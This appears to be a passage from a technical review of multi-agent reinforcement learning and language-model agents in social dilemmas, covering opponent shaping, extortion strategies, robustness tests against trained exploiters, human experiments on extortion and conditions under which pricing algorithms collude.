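The trained agents cooperate with one another, lose little to defectors and take some advantage of unconditional cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, they play much like tit-for-tat. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat also worked in that game but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

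The averages in the first row mix two different outcomes. In each splitting game, two of the eight runs ended at the payoff of constant greed, so the other six must have averaged about 119 points in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, roughly 93% of the maximum in both. Piche and colleagues trace the failures to a numerical problem. The probabilities that the model assigned to its text during play diverged from those computed in training, and its output drifted from the required format. The method also failed on Olmo 3, a model from another family, with the settings chosen for Qwen. All three runs ended up producing malformed text after about 400 steps.

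If the strength of the correction, β, is too large, an agent can increase the correction by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. The researchers chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

They also removed one component at a time and ran each variant with three seeds. Without the correction, all runs became greedy in all three games, even with the buffer. Without the buffer, the agents became greedy in Split No-Comm but did about as well as with it in Trust-and-Split. Without the shared-seed baseline, learning stalled in Trust-and-Split.

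Finally, Piche and colleagues froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new agents against them with ordinary GRPO. Over eight seeds, the new agents failed to exploit the frozen agents and learned to cooperate. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the experiment used only one training method for the exploiter. GRPO had made models greedy in self-play, but it produced cooperation without a shaping term when the co-player was fixed and reciprocated. In a language model, as in a small network, an ordinary policy gradient can evidently pick up the co-player's reaction through the return, but in self-play there was too little reaction to pick up.

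### Steering a language model between episodes

A language model can also steer another language model whose weights change as it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) presents a method for this called ShapeLLM, based on M-FOS and SHAPER. Language models lack SHAPER's recurrent memory, so ShapeLLM puts a record of past play in the shaper's prompt. The record contains the last round and a count of each outcome since the start of the trial.

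A trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds, played in five parallel games. The co-player is a naive learner that sees only the previous round and updates its weights after every episode. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward. Both players are copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, trained with PPO, and each move is a single token. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

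| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation raised | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In Chicken, each pair of naive learners settled on one of the two equilibria, in which one player swerves and the other goes straight. The shaper always got the equilibrium it preferred. Its co-player had no better reply, so this outcome is stable.

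The exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma is stranger, because the naive learner earned 0.10 a round when it could have secured 1 by always defecting. As Garcia Segura and colleagues note, the shaper earned more than any extortion strategy could. During training, the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady while the co-player kept cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. By the end, the co-player may have been so certain to cooperate that it almost never tried defecting, and so never learned that defecting paid more. Training the co-player further against the frozen shaper, with a larger bonus for exploration, would test this. If the co-player soon learned to defect, the shaper would have exploited its lack of exploration.

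In the last two rows, the shaper steers its co-player towards cooperation. In Stag Hunt, nine of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag. Both players prefer that outcome, so the shaper only had to coordinate. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner kept the usual payoffs, but the shaper earned most from mutual cooperation. This result shows that a shaper can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, but not that a selfish shaper would do so.

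The method also worked against co-players that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 a round in the prisoner's dilemma. But Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each co-player, so no single shaper had to work out which one it faced. Their two main set-ups pair a naive learner with either another naive learner or a shaper, so they don't test what happens when two shapers meet. Weis and colleagues found that extortion turned into cooperation at that step.

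### More history, less cooperation

In the mechanism Weis and colleagues describe, an agent influences its co-player by adding moves to the record of the episode. With language models, a longer record often hurts, although this mechanism might lead one to expect it to help.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of seven models play each other in four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the prompt showed. Cooperation declined as the prompt showed more rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions when it saw two past rounds, and in 20.6% when it saw 80. Much of the cooperation returned when the researchers replaced the record with an equally long one of invented cooperative rounds, so the models were reacting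 to what the record contained. One defection provokes another, and in a long record both stay visible for many rounds.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, asked which stage of training produces this decline. They took seven open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and compared three saved versions of each: after pretraining, after further training on demonstrations, and after a final stage of training on preferences or rewards. The 21 versions played seven dilemmas against copies of themselves for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round. Averaged over the six games with two possible actions, cooperation changed as follows:

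| Version | Change from 2 to 40 visible rounds, in percentage points | Models that declined |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | −1.2 | 2 of 7 |
| Trained on demonstrations | −8.1 | 7 of 7 |
| Trained on preferences or rewards | −10.9 | 7 of 7 |

Most of the extra decline appears after the training on demonstrations, but its size is very uncertain because there are only seven models. After this training, the average difference from the pretrained versions is 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 13.7, calculated from the reported spread. For the final versions, the difference is 9.8 points and the interval is further from zero.

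In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, the pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time on average when given a record of 40 rounds. The post-trained versions cooperated only 9–16% of the time. The pretrained models are not simply better cooperators, though, because their rate was close to chance and hardly changed as cooperation became less valuable to the other players. If a model barely responds to payoffs or history, its cooperation won't fall much as the record grows, but a co-player can't steer it either.

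Post-trained models respond to history, but their responses don't always reflect planning for future rounds. Liu, Du and colleagues gave them saved records from a public goods game, in which each player decides whether to contribute to a shared pot. Seeing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after training on demonstrations and by 22 points after the final stage of training. When the prompt said this was the last round, seeing the record still lowered contributions by 16 and 12 points, respectively. Keeping one's money always pays more in the last round, so a player choosing a best response would ignore the record.

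How such a co-player's behaviour changes matters to a learner trying to steer it, but its motive doesn't. Suppose the co-player cooperates with a probability equal to the learner's share of cooperation in the last L rounds. One more cooperative move by the learner raises that probability by 1/L in each of the next L rounds, which adds up to one extra cooperative move by the co-player on average, whatever the value of L. The length of the record therefore doesn't change the learner's incentive to cooperate, apart from the effects of discounting and the end of the game.

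But suppose the co-player cooperates only if the learner cooperated in at least half of the visible rounds, and the two are stuck in mutual defection. With two visible rounds, one cooperative move is enough to make the co-player cooperate again. With 40, the learner needs 20 such moves and loses a point on each before it sees any response. If it cooperates by accident in 10% of rounds, the chance that a given stretch of 40 rounds contains enough cooperation is about two in ten billion. A learner trained by policy gradient would therefore almost never receive the reward for restoring cooperation, even though an unforgiving co-player with a long memory can give it a good reason to preserve cooperation once established.

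The language models in both studies were frozen. Training them on the game itself could make them more forgiving. Liu, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. After this training, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 points across all four games with 80 visible rounds. However, 98% of the examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may have learned partly to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. Because the model was playing a copy of itself, unconditional cooperation would also raise these scores without making the model reciprocate.

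The training experiments described above avoid most of this problem. The games of Piche and colleagues last only ten rounds, and ShapeLLM condenses the record into four counts. Anyone who tried to reproduce the 100-round games of Weis and colleagues with full transcripts would face the problem.

### Inferring a co-player from its moves

The mixed pool worked only when the learner had to infer what kind of co-player it faced. Language models may be worse at this than their fluency suggests. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tested them in repeated hide-and-seek, where the seeker wins if both players make the same choice and the hider wins if they don't. The opponents were programs, some of which modelled the other player. Their rules were known, so a language model's predictions could be compared with the true probability of each move.

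In a small test of 54 decisions, giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's true beliefs raised the share of its choices that matched the best action from 66.7% to 96.3%. Asking it to state its own estimate of those beliefs first, or to keep notes, did not reliably improve its predictions.

Xie and colleagues ran a smaller training experiment similar to the ablation in which Weis and colleagues revealed the co-player's identity. They trained Qwen 2.5 to predict the opponent's next move from the history and a description of the opponent. When they removed the description, the mean squared error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description missing from half of the examples lowered the error without it to 0.034, while the same amount of further training with the description always present lowered it only to 0.049. This fits the idea that a learner given labels gains little by learning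 from history. However, the improvement varied with the opponent, and predictions for the simplest learning opponent became worse.

### How far these studies test the diverse-pool claim

The buffer used by Piche and colleagues is somewhat like a mixed pool, since the learner meets several co-players without being told which is which. But a mixed pool also needs co-players that call for different replies, and the buffer's past versions of the learner lie along a single path from the original model to a greedy one. If few of them reciprocate, asking for everything is the best reply to nearly all of them, and the learner gains nothing by working out which one it faces. The account of Weis and colleagues predicts greed in such a pool, so the runs that became greedy with a buffer but no Advantage Alignment would not count against it. Measuring how strongly each stored adapter reciprocates would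 show whether this explanation is right.

Xie and colleagues also report testing a GRPO-trained model against a range of scripted opponents. Against a simple win-stay, lose-shift player, it won 38.3 and 33.4 points out of a possible 50 in its two roles. It roughly broke even against a more sophisticated program and lost to GPT-5.4. Hide-and-seek is a game of pure conflict, so these results can't show whether adaptation leads to cooperation. There was also no matching test before training.

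A search of preprints up to autumn 2026 found no experiment that trains language models against a diverse pool of co-players in a social dilemma, so it is still a conjecture that the mechanism transfers to them. There is evidence for parts of it, since language models react to history, learners can exploit frozen models, and ordinary reinforcement learning leads to cooperation against a fixed reciprocator. Evidence is missing on the later steps, namely whether two language models that have learned to exploit others become cooperative when they meet, and whether a mixed pool brings this about without a curriculum.

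The prisoner's dilemma would be a practical starting point because it takes relatively little compute. Piche and colleagues needed about six hours on one high-end GPU for each training run of ten-round games, and tabular agents need no language model. However, ten rounds may be too few to reward inferring a co-player's type. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, defecting once to distinguish an unconditional cooperator from tit-for-tat loses 1 point against tit-for-tat and gains 8 against the cooperator. The test is therefore worthwhile only if more than one in nine of these co-players cooperates unconditionally. Over 100 rounds, the threshold falls to about one in a hundred. Longer games would strengthen the incentive to infer but also introduce the effects of a long record, so the experimenter should vary the number of visible rounds separately from the length of the game.

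The experimenter should also start all three kinds of run (with the pool, without it, and with labelled co-players) from the same version of the same model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) found that cooperation rates across 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, so the starting point could easily account for a difference in outcome. To see whether the learner infers its co-player's type, the experimenter could adapt a method from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026). After each sentence of a model's reasoning, the method estimates the probability the model assigns to facing an unconditional cooperator and the probability that the model will defect.

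The pool has to vary in how its members respond to the learner. In larger games, where five cooperation probabilities can't describe a strategy, the pool could be built from different language models, but their wide range of cooperation rates would not be enough to ensure this variation.

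## Testing whether learned cooperation holds up

Agents that cooperate at the end of training may do so only with the partners they trained with. A new partner may respond differently, and one that is still learning may find a weakness that no training partner exploited. An experimenter can check for both problems by freezing the agent and pairing it with new partners, including some that are still learning.

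### Training a fresh exploiter

The main test is to train a new exploiter against the frozen agent, starting from random weights, and record what both players earn. As with the PPI exploiter, one payoff alone doesn't show which player earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the two payoffs together distinguish the main outcomes:

| Exploiter, per round | Frozen agent, per round | Likely explanation |
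|---|---|---|
| About 1 | About 1 | The agent's cooperation holds |
| Above 1 | Between 0 and 1 | The agent gives in to extortion |
| Above 0 | Below 0 | The exploiter has found a flaw, since the agent would do better by always defecting |
| About 0 | About 0 | The agent never forgives, or the exploiter never learned to cooperate |

Pairing the frozen agent with a scripted tit-for-tat player helps explain the last outcome. If tit-for-tat earns 1 per round, cooperation was possible and the exploiter failed to find it.

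A weak exploiter can also make a weak agent look safe. The experimenter should therefore train the same exploiter against a target known to be exploitable, such as a network trained only against tabular agents, and give the exploiter enough time to learn. The language model trained against GPT-5 nano began to exploit it only after about 150 training steps, so a shorter test would have missed the problem. Lee and colleagues made exploiters part of DUOS's training, but the final test still needs new ones.

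These tests need many seeds, because some runs that reach cooperation later fall back to defection, as some of Weis and colleagues' A2C runs did. Even if ten runs out of ten succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Results should also be listed run by run, because an average cooperation rate of 0.8 could come from ten fairly cooperative runs or from eight that cooperate fully and two that defect.

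### Playing other partners

Against an unconditional defector, a sound agent loses a few points while it learns that its partner always defects, and almost none after that. An agent that keeps losing close to 1 point per round is cooperating regardless of what its partner does.

The right result against an unconditional cooperator depends on the agent's purpose. A purely selfish agent should earn nearly 2 a round, and one that earns 1 has failed to exploit its partner. But if the agent is meant to deal fairly with people, earning 2 a round is a failure, because it means the agent cooperates only with partners who can retaliate.

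Unseen partners should include agents from other random seeds and other training methods. An agent that earns 1 a round with partners from its own run and close to 0 with other partners has probably learned a private convention, such as an opening sequence that identifies its training partners. Partners that occasionally defect by mistake test whether the agent can repair cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players fail this test because after one mistake they take turns defecting, which earns each an average of half a point a round.

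### Refusing an unequal split

An agent that plays its best response to a fixed extortioner gives in. To resist, it has to forgo some cooperation that would benefit it, so that the extortioner earns less when it demands more. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) call a fixed memory-one strategy unbending if the extortioner's payoff against it does not depend on φ, the constant that sets how strongly the extortioner reacts to a single round, and falls whenever the extortioner raises its extortion factor χ.

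Generous tit-for-tat is an example. Suppose a player always reciprocates cooperation and forgives one defection in four. With the payoffs used here, this policy also enforces a linear relation: the player falls short of 1 point a round by 2.5 times as much as its co-player does. If the co-player is an extortioner that earns u, the player earns u/χ, and the two relations together give

$$1-\frac{u}{\chi}=2.5\,(1-u)\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=\frac{1.5\,\chi}{2.5\,\chi-1}$$

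The table compares this player with one that gives in, with the extortioner's payoff first:

| Extortion factor | Co-player always cooperates | Co-player plays generous tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fair split) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1.20, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.29, 0.43 | 0.69, 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.43, 0.14 | 0.63, 0.06 |

At a factor of 3, refusing lowers the player's own payoff by 0.20 a round and the extortioner's by 0.59. An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will lower it to 1, and the player then earns 1 instead of the 0.43 it would get by giving in.

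This works for any rate of forgiveness above zero and below one half. At exactly one half, the extortioner earns 1 whatever its factor, so it loses nothing by demanding more. The policy that two identical extortioners reached in an earlier example forgives two defections in seven, so it is unbending. Wolfe and Plotkin's population came to forgive close to half of all defections, which is near the upper limit.

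Chen and Fu also classify Pavlov as unbending, but this depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs used here, an extortioner earns 3χ/(5χ + 4) per round against Pavlov, which rises with χ from about 0.33 towards 0.6. Pavlov is unbending only if the two players together earn less when one exploits the other than when both defect. Chen and Fu show that Pavlov can even outscore the extortioner under such payoffs.

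An unbending player can also steer learners that don't start as extortioners. A companion paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, studies a learner that looks only at the last move and adapts to a fixed unbending player. For one class of unbending strategies, reciprocating all cooperation is always best for the learner if the benefit of cooperation is at least 1.62 (the golden ratio) times its cost. Below that ratio, constant defection is sometimes better.

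The ratio here is 2, but an exploiter that learns by gradient updates may still fail to learn to cooperate with an agent that would reward it for doing so. One unbending strategy of this class always cooperates after mutual cooperation, half the time after being exploited, never after exploiting the other player, and one time in eight after mutual defection. Against it, a learner earns 1 a round by reciprocating fully and 0.4 by always defecting. But if the learner never cooperates after the strategy defects, and does so less than a third of the time after it cooperates, reciprocating slightly more often lowers the learner's payoff, so training pushes it back to defection.

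The argument requires the unbending player to keep its strategy fixed while the extortioner adapts. If the player keeps updating to raise its own reward, it may give in first. But optimisation can produce an unbending strategy before play begins. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) describes PSO Gambler, a strategy found by a machine learning search that turned out to be unbending.

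### How people respond to extortion

People also turn down unequal splits. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. Two programs were extortionate, with factors of 3 and 1.5, and two were generous. The generous programs also gave the students a reason to cooperate, but were not designed to earn more than the students. The students did not know that they were playing a program or how long the game would last. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10. If only one player defected, the defector received €0.50 and the other player nothing.

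Every student would have earned the most by always cooperating, but they cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 67.7% with the generous ones. The two extortionate programs outscored their opponents but earned only €0.192 and €0.208 a round, while the generous ones earned €0.235 and €0.237. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 playing a generous one.

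This refusal worked as a punishment. When students cooperated 10 percentage points less with the harsher extortioner, it lost €0.029 a round and they lost €0.011. Its loss was 2.6 times theirs, close to the 3 times that its extortion factor implies.

The students may have cared about fairness, or they may not have had enough time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) tested both explanations with 256 students. It used the harsher extortioner and the more generous of the two generous programs, varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds), and told half the students that they faced a computer. Extortion did better than generosity only when the game was long and the students knew they faced a computer. In that case, extortion earned 2.94 points a round and generosity 2.26,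 where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection 1. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When students did not know that they faced a computer, generosity earned more even over 500 rounds, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

None of these programs could change its strategy, so the experiments show that people punish extortion but can't show whether punishment gets them better terms. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) put people in the extortioner's role and offered some of them a €10 bonus linked to outcompeting their partners. The partners often defected in response, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Punishment can work only on an extortioner that wants a high payoff in the game itself. An exploiter trained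 to maximise its lead over the agent would be just as hard to discourage.

Whether extortion succeeds also depends on the players' alternatives. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to extort one another, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had more strategic power than their partners. Those who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents on average, while their partners earned 16.1. In groups without an extortioner, the stronger and weaker players both earned 22.1 cents.

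### Cooperating without being exploited

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), a method from October 2026, tries to build both cooperation and retaliation into a learner that sees only its own rewards. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, start from a function Q(s, a, b), which estimates the agent's return if it plays a and the co-player plays b in situation s. A second network predicts the co-player's response g(a) to each action the agent might take. The agent then learns a cooperative policy from

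$$Q^C(s,a,b)=Q(s,a,b)+\alpha\,Q(s,g(a),a)$$

The last term swaps the roles. It uses the agent's own experience to estimate what the co-player will get, and α sets its weight. Subtracting the term instead of adding it gives a second policy aimed at harming the co-player.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the player it exploits gets 0. With α = 1, the value of an action in a single round is the sum of both players' rewards. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy therefore favours cooperating with everyone, which a learner can exploit. A PPO agent trained against this policy earned 3.7 a round, while the RQA agent earned 0.7.

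The full method therefore switches between the two policies. After each move, the agent calculates how much worse the co-player's action was for the agent than the action expected from a cooperative partner. It adds this difference to a running total that can't fall below zero. When the total exceeds a threshold, the agent plays the harmful policy for K rounds, resets the total, and returns to cooperation.

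How well this deters exploitation depends on how many defections trigger punishment (n) and how many rounds of mutual defection follow (K). Suppose each defection adds the same amount towards the trigger. The exploiter gains 1 point from each of the n defections and loses 2 points in each of the K punishment rounds, so repeated exploitation gains more than it loses if n is greater than 2K. Even if the punishment is longer, an exploiter that can count may still defect n − 1 times without being punished.

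In the prisoner's dilemma, the full method passed the test against PPO. The two players together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, whether the RQA agent was frozen in advance or learned alongside PPO. A round with one defector yields only 4 in total, so the split must have been nearly equal. Two PPO agents together earned 2. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, the total was 19.3 out of 20 with a frozen agent but 16.8 when both were learning, and the latter total doesn't show which player earned more.

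The cooperation between two RQA agents is weaker evidence, because the added term makes each agent value the other's payoff. The method also requires a game in which both players have the same actions and similar incentives, and so far it handles only two players. Morri and colleagues say it needs no access to the co-player's policy, but their training loss includes an average over the co-player's action probabilities. With an outside co-player, these probabilities would have to be estimated from that player's moves.

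### From matrix games to CleanUp-lite

In larger games, cooperating or defecting takes a series of moves. In CleanUp-lite, two players move around a grid with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. An apple is worth 1 point. Cleaning the river earns nothing, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A player can also zap the other, who then can't move for several steps. An exploiter may leave all the cleaning to its partner, zap its partner to keep the apples, or do both.

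Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG agents in this game over five seeds, first only against naive learners. Both the COALA-PG agents and the naive learners earned more than their counterparts did under other training methods, although the naive learners did more of the cleaning. The COALA-PG agents got the naive learners to zap less, which left more time to harvest while the river was clean and helps explain the higher earnings. Reporting only the gap between the two payoffs would leave out the naive learners' gain.

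In a pool that also contained other learning-aware agents, the COALA-PG agents earned more with one another than agents trained by the other methods. They divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less over the course of training. They also zapped less than the agents trained against naive learners alone, so each seems to have discouraged the other from zapping. The partners in these results all came from the training pool. Testing against a new exploiter would show whether an agent keeps cleaning for a partner that never does.

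Retaliation is less useful in CleanUp-lite than in the prisoner's dilemma. A zapped partner can't clean, so zapping also hurts the player that does it. Morri and colleagues paired PPO with both versions of their agent. The version that retaliates attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the purely cooperative one. PPO cleaned more with the retaliating version, but the pair's total reward was 16, compared with 18 with the cooperative version and 14 for two PPO agents. With five runs and standard deviations of up to 5, the ranking of the three pairings is uncertain.

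### The investment game

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies choose how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors choose which companies to fund. Climate damage harms all companies, so each benefits from what the others spend.

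The original simulation was not a social dilemma. Even when the researchers gave investors an overwhelming incentive to favour green companies, total wealth hardly changed. Their analysis of a simplified version explains why the effectiveness of spending matters. If it is too low, nobody should spend anything, and if it is high enough, each company spends out of self-interest. A dilemma exists only between these levels, where spending benefits the group but not the company that pays. The researchers found such a range in the full simulation by making spending 70 times as effective. The same check is worth running in any new game before crediting a method with solving a dilemma.

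In the modified game, Advantage Alignment agents produced more total wealth than any of the PPO agents, spread investment more evenly, and reduced climate risk to its minimum of 0.48. They also spent the least on mitigation. The PPO agents without green incentives spent too much on mitigation and at the wrong times, whereas free riders would spend too little. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better coordination rather than from resisting the temptation to defect.

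PPO agents rewarded for the sum of everyone's payoffs failed to find the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment maintained its results with up to ten agents. But all the Advantage Alignment companies shared one set of parameters, and so did all the investors. The PPO agents didn't share parameters, because sharing made them perform worse.

The researchers also identify a bias that helps Advantage Alignment early in training. The critic's estimates lag behind the improving policy, so recent rounds look better than expected, and the correction favours actions that benefit the other agents even if they have not reciprocated. The bias fades as the critic catches up. Some of the cooperation may therefore begin as unconditional generosity, and only a test with a selfish outsider can show whether the trained agents reciprocate.

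### Networks and opponent information

Cooperation can also depend on how often agents meet. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) placed 32 Q-learning agents on networks where each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours and sees only the opponent's last action. The study generated 100 networks of each of three types. In random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection.

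An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same strategy twice in a row, so cooperating now has less influence on how its next opponent treats it. Son and colleagues compare this to a lower discount factor. In networks where agents had four links on average, defection increased as random rewiring shortened the paths between them, which Son and colleagues attribute to defection spreading faster. An agent that cooperates in a sparse network should therefore also be tested in a dense one.

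In further experiments, agents could choose their partners. They learned to cooperate when they could not identify one another. When they saw the opponent's identity and only its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions, averaged over 20 seeds. With five or ten past actions visible, it recovered to over 50%. Son and colleagues explain that a defector only has to learn to exploit the partner it chooses, whereas a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. Weis and colleagues also found that revealing identity undermined cooperation, but in their experiments this was because agents no longer needed to infer the co-player's type from its play.

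### When cooperation is collusion

The players' payoffs don't include effects on anyone outside the game. If the players are sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, so their customers pay more. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, describe earlier simulations in which two Q-learners set prices without communicating and typically captured about 70% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits.

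Nisan and Zerah prove that a large class of learners, which they call domination-avoiding, can't sustain such prices. These learners almost never play an action that has nearly always done worse than some particular alternative. They include the mean-based and no-swap-regret algorithms described earlier. Being no-regret is not enough to rule these prices out, since Nisan and Zerah also construct no-regret learners that reach arbitrarily high prices.

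The proof rules out prices step by step. In this market, a lower price wins a larger share of customers but not all of them. The highest available price earns less than a somewhat lower one whatever the rival charges, so both learners eventually stop using it. The same reasoning then rules out the next-highest price, and a similar argument rules out prices that are too low, leaving only prices near the competitive level. For example, if production costs 1 and the competitive price is 3, sellers who set prices in steps of 0.1 end up charging between 2.8 and 3.2 in almost all rounds.

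The theorem assumes two sellers with equal costs and equally good products, who both use domination-avoiding learning and choose from a finite list of prices that spans the competitive one. It describes only the long run, not how soon prices fall. Most importantly, it assumes that the learners judge each price by its immediate profit. The result does not apply to Q-learners because they also count future profits, and can learn that undercutting a rival now leads to low prices later.

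Learners that avoid dominated actions cannot cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always earns more in the current round. A rule that allowed only such learners would prevent collusion between sellers, but also the cooperation that the methods in earlier sections are designed to produce. The rule would also have to specify what counts as an action. If a learner chooses among policies for a whole episode, tit-for-tat is not dominated, and neither is a pricing policy that punishes undercutting. Tests of pricing agents should therefore report what customers pay as well as what sellers earn.
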